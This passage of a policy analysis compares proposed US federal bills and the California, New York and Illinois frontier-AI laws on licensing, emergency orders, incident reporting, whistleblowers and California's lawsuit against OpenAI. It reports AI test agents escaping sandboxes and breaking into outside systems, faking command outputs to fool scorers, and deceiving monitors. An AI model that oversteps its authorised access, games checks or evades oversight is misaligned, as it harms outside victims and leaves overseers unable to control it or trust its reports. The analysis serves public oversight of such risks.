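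The July bill would not directly prohibit a model that failed. Its penalties in this area are for failing to hire a verifier, withholding access or records, missing reports and making false statements. A developer would have to describe how it planned to fix a problem, but would not have to carry out the plan unless the Under Secretary wrote rules making corrections mandatory. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three newer bills.

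The SAFE AI draft requires models to meet government standards and lets the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a company to keep meaningful human oversight of its work, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Binding standards are easier to enforce than a requirement to balance costs and benefits, but somebody has to keep them up to date. A usable standard for cyber risk might require further safeguards for any model that solves a specified cyber range, and set how often officials must replace that range.

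### Whether internal use counts

A law limited to releases would not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack. The July bill covers internal use. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The developer must normally send the government a summary of the risks of internal use every three months, and verifiers must assess the same risks. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary can suspend internal use or development.

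The bill's definition of a large developer leaves a gap. To count as large, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would not qualify, so it would need neither a framework nor a verifier. Such a laboratory is the kind that might keep its most capable model to itself. A drafter could close the gap by covering any company that meets either test.

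The SAFE AI draft requires testing before internal deployment as well as before release. The drafter has to define when internal deployment starts. If it starts only when a company gives a model to its whole engineering staff, the testing requirement applies too late, because agents can reach the internet during training or a test. A better starting point is the first time a company runs a model with access to tools and with its safeguards off.

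The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before release. A company that never released its model would not need a licence unless the bill counted internal use as release. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers suspending deployed models, and its power over internal use is less certain.

### What happens if the regulator is late

Any deadline for an official decision needs a rule for what happens when the official misses it. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if the developer may then go ahead, and will hold back safe ones if the developer has to keep waiting.

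The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined favors the developer. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI did not finish in time. The Institute concludes that CAISI's capacity would limit how effective such a requirement could be. A developer would also have some reason to submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

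A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act normally makes the developer wait for approval. This protects the public better when testers are short of staff, but it also lets officials block a model by never making a decision. One solution is to start the review period only when the developer has supplied everything the testers need, allow one extension with written reasons, and then require a decision that the developer can challenge in court.

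The July FRONTIER Act has no release deadline because it requires no approval, but delays could still weaken it. A very large developer must hire a verifier within a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed a verifier, this duty would never begin.

### Who can issue an emergency order, and for how long

The July bill has the most detailed emergency power. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary decision that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons.

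| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | The developer's time to ask for a hearing runs out |
| 40 | The Secretary's decision is due, if the developer asked for a hearing on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | A final order lapses, if the Secretary issued it just before day 45 and did not renew it |

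If the Secretary decides the hearing early, the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary must lift any order once the danger has passed or the developer has met the conditions for ending it.

The developer benefits if the Secretary is late. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and a developer that asks for a hearing is entitled to a decision before the final order. If that decision has not come by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts, even if the model is still dangerous. A safer rule would let a court briefly extend the provisional order when the Secretary shows good cause.

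The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, and so could exempt trusted organisations in the first order rather than two weeks later as Commerce did in June. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's outputs. This would stop a developer from evading an order by distilling the suspended model into a new one.

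The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable possibility of disaster, a "present" one could be any such possibility that exists today. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend most cyber-capable models at any time. A court might reject that reading because it would give the word "imminent" no effect, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring evidence that serious harm is likely within a stated period.

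The SAFE AI draft's emergency power would apply to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The AI Kill Switch Act, unveiled after the Hugging Face attack, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

### How a company appeals

The June export directive gave Anthropic no hearing and almost no prospect of ordinary court review. The July bill would provide for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. The developer could also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful.

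However, this protection comes late. Apart from some constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June directive lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before a judge could consider it. The hearing would come sooner than court review, but the Secretary would make the final decision and could choose the hearing officer. A judge with a security clearance could review the most urgent orders within a few days while they remained in effect.

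The duty to hand over all the evidence has no stated exception for classified information. A Secretary who relied on an NSA test might have to choose between disclosing it and losing the case. The usual compromise is to show the material to company lawyers who have clearance and give the company an unclassified summary. The bill should provide for this explicitly, or officials may be tempted to withhold the evidence altogether.

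### When the duties begin

The July bill sets no separate start date for emergency orders, so that power would begin when the bill became law. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and begin annual audits. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier for about 18 months, even if the Under Secretary finished the licensing rules in 180 days and licensed a verifier the same day, because they would then have another year to hire one.

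Apart from emergency orders, most of the SAFE AI draft's duties would not begin for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. In 2026, models' hacking abilities improved greatly in less than nine months. A law could begin with duties that need no new rules, such as keeping test logs, giving CAISI access to models and naming someone who can halt a test.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

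Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model and gives it to its own engineers. Two weeks later, a test with better tools shows that the model can break into a well-defended network by itself. The company has no plans to release the model. Assume that each bill is law and all its duties are in effect.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company would have to act first by applying its own safety framework, which must explain how it decides whether to keep using such a model. It would not have to file an incident report, because a new ability is not a "critical safety incident" without something else, such as a loss of control. The verifier would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that its earlier favourable assessment no longer held. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within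 72 hours. The engineers could keep using the model until the company stopped them or the Secretary issued an order.

If the MONITOR Act's licence applies only to release, the company could also keep using the model. The licence would protect outsiders from a deliberate launch but not from an agent that escaped during internal work. Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would have tested the model before the engineers got it. The evaluators might have missed the ability, since it appeared only with better tools, but they would still be inside the company when the new result arrived. The Commerce Secretary could then issue an emergency order.

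| | July FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act first | The company, then its verifier | Nobody needs to approve internal use, if the licence covers only release | Government evaluators, before internal use begins |
| Who can stop the model | The Commerce Secretary | The licensing authority, if the company seeks a release | The Commerce Secretary |
| When | As soon as the Secretary makes a preliminary decision | Before release | Before internal use if the model fails the standards, or later by emergency order |

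The SAFE AI draft handles this case best because someone outside the company would examine the model before the company's engineers relied on it. For its first 18 months, though, the draft would offer little beyond the emergency order, which officials can use only if they learn about the result.

### The case for licensing

The main argument for licensing is that some harm from a release is irreversible. A developer cannot recall published weights or recover data that a model has helped someone steal. An emergency order also depends on an official noticing the danger in time. Even OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and a government would probably have been slower. Licensing requires a model to be examined before it causes harm, and requires the developer, which has most of the evidence, to show that the model is safe enough.

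Whether this is worth the delay depends partly on how good the examiners are. A review pays for itself if

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the model would do serious harm, c is the chance that the review would prevent it, H is the size of the harm and D is the cost of delay. Suppose a review costs defenders and customers $300 million and the harm would be $20 billion. If reviewers would catch half of the dangerous models, the review is worthwhile when p is above 3 per cent. If they would catch only one in ten, p has to be above 15 per cent. A licence from an incompetent agency may therefore do more harm than having no licence, because it adds delay and gives false reassurance.

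The case for licensing is strongest for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can reverse publication. It is weaker for a model that the developer will first offer to a small group and can withdraw within minutes. A law could therefore require approval before a developer publishes weights or sells general access, but only advance notice of a limited trial.

Supporters also argue that the alternative to a statute is now improvised regulation, not a free market. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) prefers a federal statute to improvised export controls that give developers no due process. But a bad statute could be worse than none. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but still judged it harmful overall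 because it would have overridden so many state laws.

### Delay, incumbents and weak agencies

Licensing delays access to new models for defenders as well as everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release, and a formal process with hearings could take months. Meanwhile, attackers might use older models, or foreign ones that no American licence covers. A law could let vetted hospitals, utilities and security researchers use a model while the review continues. That would preserve much of the model's benefit to defenders, although small organisations with no contacts in Washington would probably be the last to get access.

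Another objection is that licensing protects established companies. They can afford lawyers and testing teams, while a newcomer may run out of money waiting for approval. The July bill reduces this problem by reserving its most expensive duties for the largest developers. Similar tiers in a licensing law could exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model, so it would be better to base exemptions on the model's tested ability and have the government pay for a small developer's first test.

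The incumbents do not necessarily want strict rules. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. If large companies expected licensing to shut out their rivals, one might expect Anthropic to ask for more of it, but a company can also gain from weak federal rules that prevent stronger ones later.

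The most serious practical objection is that the agencies are weak. Supporters can reply that the United States has few frontier developers, so a small expert staff could cover them if Congress paid for it. Congress could also introduce licensing gradually. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose text congress.wiki reproduces, would have required tests of advanced models first and then used the results to recommend licensing requirements. Officials would learn which tests work before a company's launch depended on them. Models may improve faster than officials can learn, so Congress should combine gradual licensing with an emergency power from the start.

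### Political abuse and "cybersecurity" as a reason

An official who can refuse a licence has power over every new model, including those of companies that criticise the government or won't sell to it. An emergency order is somewhat less open to abuse, because it expires and the official has to justify each renewal. But even a short suspension can ruin a product launch, and a threat to suspend may be enough to get what the official wants.

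The word "cybersecurity" makes this kind of abuse easier because officials can use it in place of a reason. They can announce that a model threatens cybersecurity without identifying what it can do, which systems are in danger, or whether a rival's model can do the same. If asked, they can say the details are secret. Lutnick did not provide any of this information in his letter to Anthropic.

The July bill has several safeguards against this. An order must describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity" and set out what would end it. Congress must get a copy within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, although with redactions. But the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for one, so a Secretary could avoid assessments by never publishing methods. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline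 for publishing the methods and requiring every final order to compare the model with others already available.

The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer cite such a risk to send a letter like the one in June, and a developer could sue if it did. But Commerce could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage or a cyber risk too small to count as catastrophic. To prevent this, Congress could apply the same procedure to any order that shuts down a model's general use inside the United States, whatever the stated reason.

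## Requiring developers to report

An emergency order is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time, and they usually depend on the developer to tell them. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois therefore require developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose test results when they release a model and report serious incidents. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who raise concerns. None of the three laws lets a state stop a model, and their incident-reporting requirements are so narrow that a developer whose model broke into another company might not have to report it to the state.

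### What each duty reveals

A safety framework lets a regulator see what a company has promised before anything goes wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If the developer promises to check the isolation of every test network, officials can hold it to that promise even though no statute sets a standard for isolation.

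Every frontier developer must publish a release report for a model by the time it deploys that model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The company writes the summaries itself and may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. California's act gives officials no express right to see the full version.

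A model kept inside the company needs no release report, but a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

Incident reports can show what a model did in practice, which may differ from what the developer expected from testing, as happened with Mythos 5.

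All these documents depend on the company's own account, but an employee can tell a regulator about a test result the company left out or an alarm that managers ignored.

### Three similar state laws

California's law came first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Springfield Business Journal reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use the same core template. They differ mainly in their deadlines, the offices that receive reports and their starting dates.

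| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports incidents | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
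| Incident duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual incident summaries start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, starts the 72-hour reporting period either when a developer determines that an incident occurred or when it has a reasonable belief that one did. A developer might argue that it can wait for a formal determination. This would defeat the purpose of the reasonable belief test, so a court would probably use whichever moment came first. Illinois avoided the problem by using only reasonable belief.

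New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement naming their owners and three contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous. In an emergency, the statement is mainly useful as a list of people officials can call.

All three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws. Officials may still share incident reports with other parts of government. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing them, whereas New York officials may choose whether to consider those risks.

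### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It is any one of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
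- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

A catastrophic risk, as in the FRONTIER Act, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. On the most natural reading, the second event on the list requires a report only after harm on this scale has occurred.

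These definitions leave out much of what a cyber regulator would want to know. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft until somebody was physically hurt, and by then the service might have been running the model for months.

The laws' 24-hour rule for emergencies has the same weakness. A developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but the rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a model were inside a hospital's network and about to shut down equipment, the rule might not apply until a patient was injured, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

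### The AI Incident Reporting Act

By contrast, a bill in Congress would require developers to report dangerous activity even if it has caused no harm. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477 and shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

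The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred. This includes:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission;
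- theft of weights, or an attempted theft that could have succeeded;
- capabilities that could seriously help attackers against important software or infrastructure;
- near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented.

The third category covers test results. If a company found that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, it would have to tell Commerce within a week, even if the model had never attacked anyone.

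The first category may be too broad. At the rate of faked command outputs that METR found at OpenAI, a test with 10,000 agents would produce about 700 attempts to fool a scorer. An exception for tests would exclude some of them, and Commerce could further reduce the number of reports by letting a developer describe repeated behaviour in a single one.

The bill would also protect developers that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use a report to prevent danger or enforce the reporting duty, and victims could still sue using evidence from other sources. These protections should make companies more candid, but a state attorney general who learned of an intrusion from a report would have to prove the case with independent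 evidence.

### An intrusion discovered on a Monday morning

Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased frontier model with its cyber safeguards off. The model leaves the test network, enters the system of a company that processes hospital bills, and copies some records. The developer discovers this at 9:00 on Monday 1 February 2027. Nobody is hurt, the damage is $2 million, and the model has not tried to hide anything. Assume Congress has passed the AI Incident Reporting Act unchanged and Commerce has designated the model.

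None of the three states requires a report of this incident. Nobody accessed the model's weights, nobody was injured, the model did not deceive its developer, and the damage was one five-hundredth of the amount that counts as a catastrophe. An unsupervised cyberattack is one kind of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, but only if the potential harm is large enough.

The federal bill would require a report by the following Monday because the model got into a system without permission. The bill makes an exception for behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it. The developer might claim this exception because the test was designed to elicit hacking, but the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, and the model attacked a real company. The developer would also have to show that the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in deployment.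 OpenAI's comparison of its models under test and customer conditions is the sort of evidence it would need.

Small changes to the facts produce different answers.

| What happened | California | New York and Illinois | AI Incident Reporting Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model copied records but hurt nobody and hid nothing | No report | No report | By Monday 8 February |
| The developer lost control of the model, and the intrusion injured a patient | By Tuesday 16 February | By 9:00 on Thursday 4 February | By Monday 8 February, or sooner if serious danger continues |
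| The model deceived the developer's monitors but hurt nobody | By Tuesday 16 February, if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | By 9:00 on Thursday 4 February, on the same condition | By Monday 8 February |

The second row assumes that the developer learned of the injury along with the intrusion. If it learned of the injury only at 15:00 on Wednesday, the New York and Illinois deadline would move to 15:00 on Saturday and California's to Thursday 18 February. Each state's deadline runs from when the developer learns the fact that makes the event reportable, which may be well after it learns of the intrusion. In any of the three states, if the incident still threatened someone's life, the developer would also have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

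The second row also assumes that the developer lost control, which none of the state laws defines. The developer could argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the model off at any moment. A prosecutor could reply that the developer failed to keep the model inside the test. Legislators could settle this by defining loss of control to include any action the model takes outside the systems the developer authorised. That would not help in the first row, because the laws would still require an injury.

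The third row depends on what counts as monitoring. A model that falsified its activity logs to hide the intrusion would probably qualify. Fooling an automatic scorer qualifies less clearly, because a scorer measures performance and may have no role in controlling the model. Even if the deception qualified, the developer would have to judge whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could often convince itself that it did not.

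### Protecting employees

California forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporting employee monthly and share the reports with directors every quarter.

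An employee who sues has an advantage. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal.

Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice agents using a message board during training might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that reduced the number of eligible people. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Their removal matters for cyber tests because staff at a contractor such as Irregular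 might be the first to see an open internet connection.

Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves intact. Illinois uses the same narrow definition but amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the new act. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

These protections work best combined with the framework duty. An unauthorised intrusion may not be a critical safety incident, but a company that breaks a promise in its own framework violates the act. If the company promised in its framework to halt a test after a serious alarm, and managers let the test continue, an employee could report that to the attorney general without having to show that anyone was hurt.

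### California's first year

The Hugging Face attack was the first major test of these laws, and California's law did not apply to it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake. Developers disclosed several of the 2026 incidents themselves, but under the present definition a company could keep a similar intrusion secret.

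On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's SB 53. The study describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to check their claims. This approach is meant to ease a dilemma for legislators, who may adopt bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. The study calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California still has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

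That conclusion fits the events of 2026, although the study advises officials more than it measures results. Its contributors are well informed but close to the subject. Since finishing the study, one writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

No official figures are available yet to compare with the study, because California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. The state will combine and anonymise the data. Even a count of zero would be weak evidence of safety, because the definition of an incident excludes intrusions that injure nobody.

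California may change the law. After the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reports that state lawmakers want to require companies to report losing control of AI agents, and that one lawmaker wants to set a legal threshold of a single death. A lower death threshold would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because nobody died. A duty to report loss of control probably would have, unless it also required an injury.

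New York may be able to act sooner. The RAISE Act lets its new office require more reporting if this would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require reports of any intrusion into an outside system. Developers would object that a rule cannot widen a definition the legislature wrote, but the office could reply that it was adding a separate reporting requirement and leaving the definition unchanged. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also avoids part of the problem, since three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

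### Vague promises

Critics often object that these laws produce paperwork. The developer writes its own framework and can be penalized for breaking it, so a cautious lawyer will advise promising as little as possible. A company that writes only that it "takes appropriate steps" to isolate tests tells the regulator almost nothing and will rarely be in breach.

The American Enterprise Institute still considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but not to let them describe those methods vaguely. New York's wording addresses this problem. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that a New York framework must describe in detail how the company "handles" each risk, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them.

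Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their payment may not depend on their findings. The developer must give them unredacted documents but may stop them from taking notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and kept its promises, not whether its models are safe, so an audit of a vague framework will reveal little. New York's detailed frameworks and Illinois's audits would work better together than either does alone.

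### Several reports about one incident

From January 2027, a developer with a qualifying incident may have to notify California, New York, two offices in Illinois, and possibly the European Union. Responders would have to write these reports while still investigating what their model had done.

The extra work in the United States should be modest for now, because the three states' definitions are nearly identical and the first report can be short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could prepare one document within 72 hours, send it to all three states and file corrections later. The work would grow if each state rewrote its definition separately.

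All three laws provide for a single federal report to replace the state ones. State officials would first have to designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements. The AI Incident Reporting Act would meet this test in some states and not in others:

- California could probably accept it, because seven days is shorter than 15 and the bill covers far more events.
- New York probably could not, unless Commerce used its power under the bill to set a deadline of 72 hours or less. It would also require a copy of each federal report.
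- Illinois could not, because it accepts only a federal law that also requires independent audits.

If California accepted the federal report in place of a state report, it could not use the information in it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, because the bill forbids states to use federal reports for those purposes. A separate state report carries no such restriction. Congress could fix this by letting states use a federal report for those purposes wherever it replaces one that state law would otherwise require.

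### Attack details in government files

An incident report may describe an unpatched flaw or how a model escaped from its test network. Each office that holds a copy is another target for spies and criminals, and accidentally disclosing a report could help others repeat the attack. The exemptions from public records laws keep journalists and competitors from using those laws to get the reports, but they don't protect the reports from hackers.

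The simplest precaution is to leave technical details out of the first report. Officials need to know quickly that a model has entered an outside system, whether it is still active and who is in danger. They can usually wait for the exploit code, and may never need it.

States without their own frontier AI law also want to know about attacks on their residents. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send its confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This is practical because New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator, and the RAISE Act already lets it share reports with other government bodies. One secure system would also be easier to protect than separate emails to dozens of agencies.

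However, the act exempts shared reports only from New York's own public records law. It cannot override the receiving state's records law, under which a journalist or rival developer might be able to request a copy. Before sharing a full report, New York should therefore get a binding assurance that the other state can keep it confidential. If New York cannot get that assurance, it should send only a short warning.

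## Penalising and suing developers

A company that breaks a legal duty faces consequences only if a regulator, an injured party or a prosecutor acts. A regulator usually begins by asking questions, then demands documents, and may then ask a judge to fine the company or order it to change its conduct. Injured parties can sue for damages. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but for most serious crimes they have to prove a guilty state of mind. After the Hugging Face attack, several states began investigating OpenAI, and California has sued.

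### Letters and subpoenas

In August 2026 fifteen states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of tests that led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI could legally refuse the last request, because only a court or a statute can compel a company to stop. The request to preserve evidence has more force, because a judge can penalise a company for destroying documents when it expected a lawsuit.

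California, New York and Illinois, which have frontier AI laws, did not join the letter. The coalition relied on more general laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

A subpoena is a binding demand for documents or testimony. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one on 24 August, and California served its own on 30 September. If a company withholds documents, officials have to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. California says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state sued less than seven weeks after its subpoena. In a lawsuit, it can question employees under oath and a judge can settle disputes over documents, so the case may produce useful evidence even if it never reaches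 trial.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

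EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports the state's claims about victims other than Hugging Face. The state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, in May and June. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. Agents also allegedly made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. The complaint further alleges attacks on foreign government databases that held health information and on OpenAI's own systems.

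The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring but breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, notes that Bonta's press release calls these "at least 80 cyber incidents". The complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders, so the figure does not show that OpenAI's agents broke into 80 organisations.

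The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. This may be disputed, because OpenAI's published account is that an internal alert led it to its own agents. Either way, OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the attack in time.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations.

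*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. The comparison with other laboratories could help OpenAI if a court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. It is a weaker answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself told the public.

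The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. California pleads them "on information and belief", the usual wording for facts a plaintiff does not know first-hand. Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why California used older laws

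The two legal claims rely on general California law rather than SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. One is brought under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares and has been in the state's Civil Code since 1872. California Attorney General Bonta's office says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that these prohibitions are not new, though OpenAI's technology may be.

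SB 53 would have been a poor basis for the case. It did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, and its penalty section provides for fines rather than orders to change how a company tests models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, although the text excludes only deception that a test was designed to elicit.

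The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it against a company that has broken another statute, for example by violating the duty in the newer SB 53 to follow a published safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that duty in February when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cyber risk. On 24 September Bonta's office named SB 53 and consumer protection law as means of holding laboratories accountable.

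For now, California's strongest powers over a developer's tests come from laws that do not mention AI. The state can use them without waiting for the legislature, but they give developers little advance guidance. A judge would decide afterwards whether OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were acceptable, whereas a new statute could set requirements for both before a test begins.

The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. The state can compare OpenAI's promises with its internal records, including the warnings staff received in May and June. For nuisance, it has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. Hugging Face is one company, so California argues that unsafe tests threaten everyone who uses the internet. This broad approach has some precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old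 houses because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. But the paint was already in those houses, while much of the danger in the OpenAI case lies in future tests.

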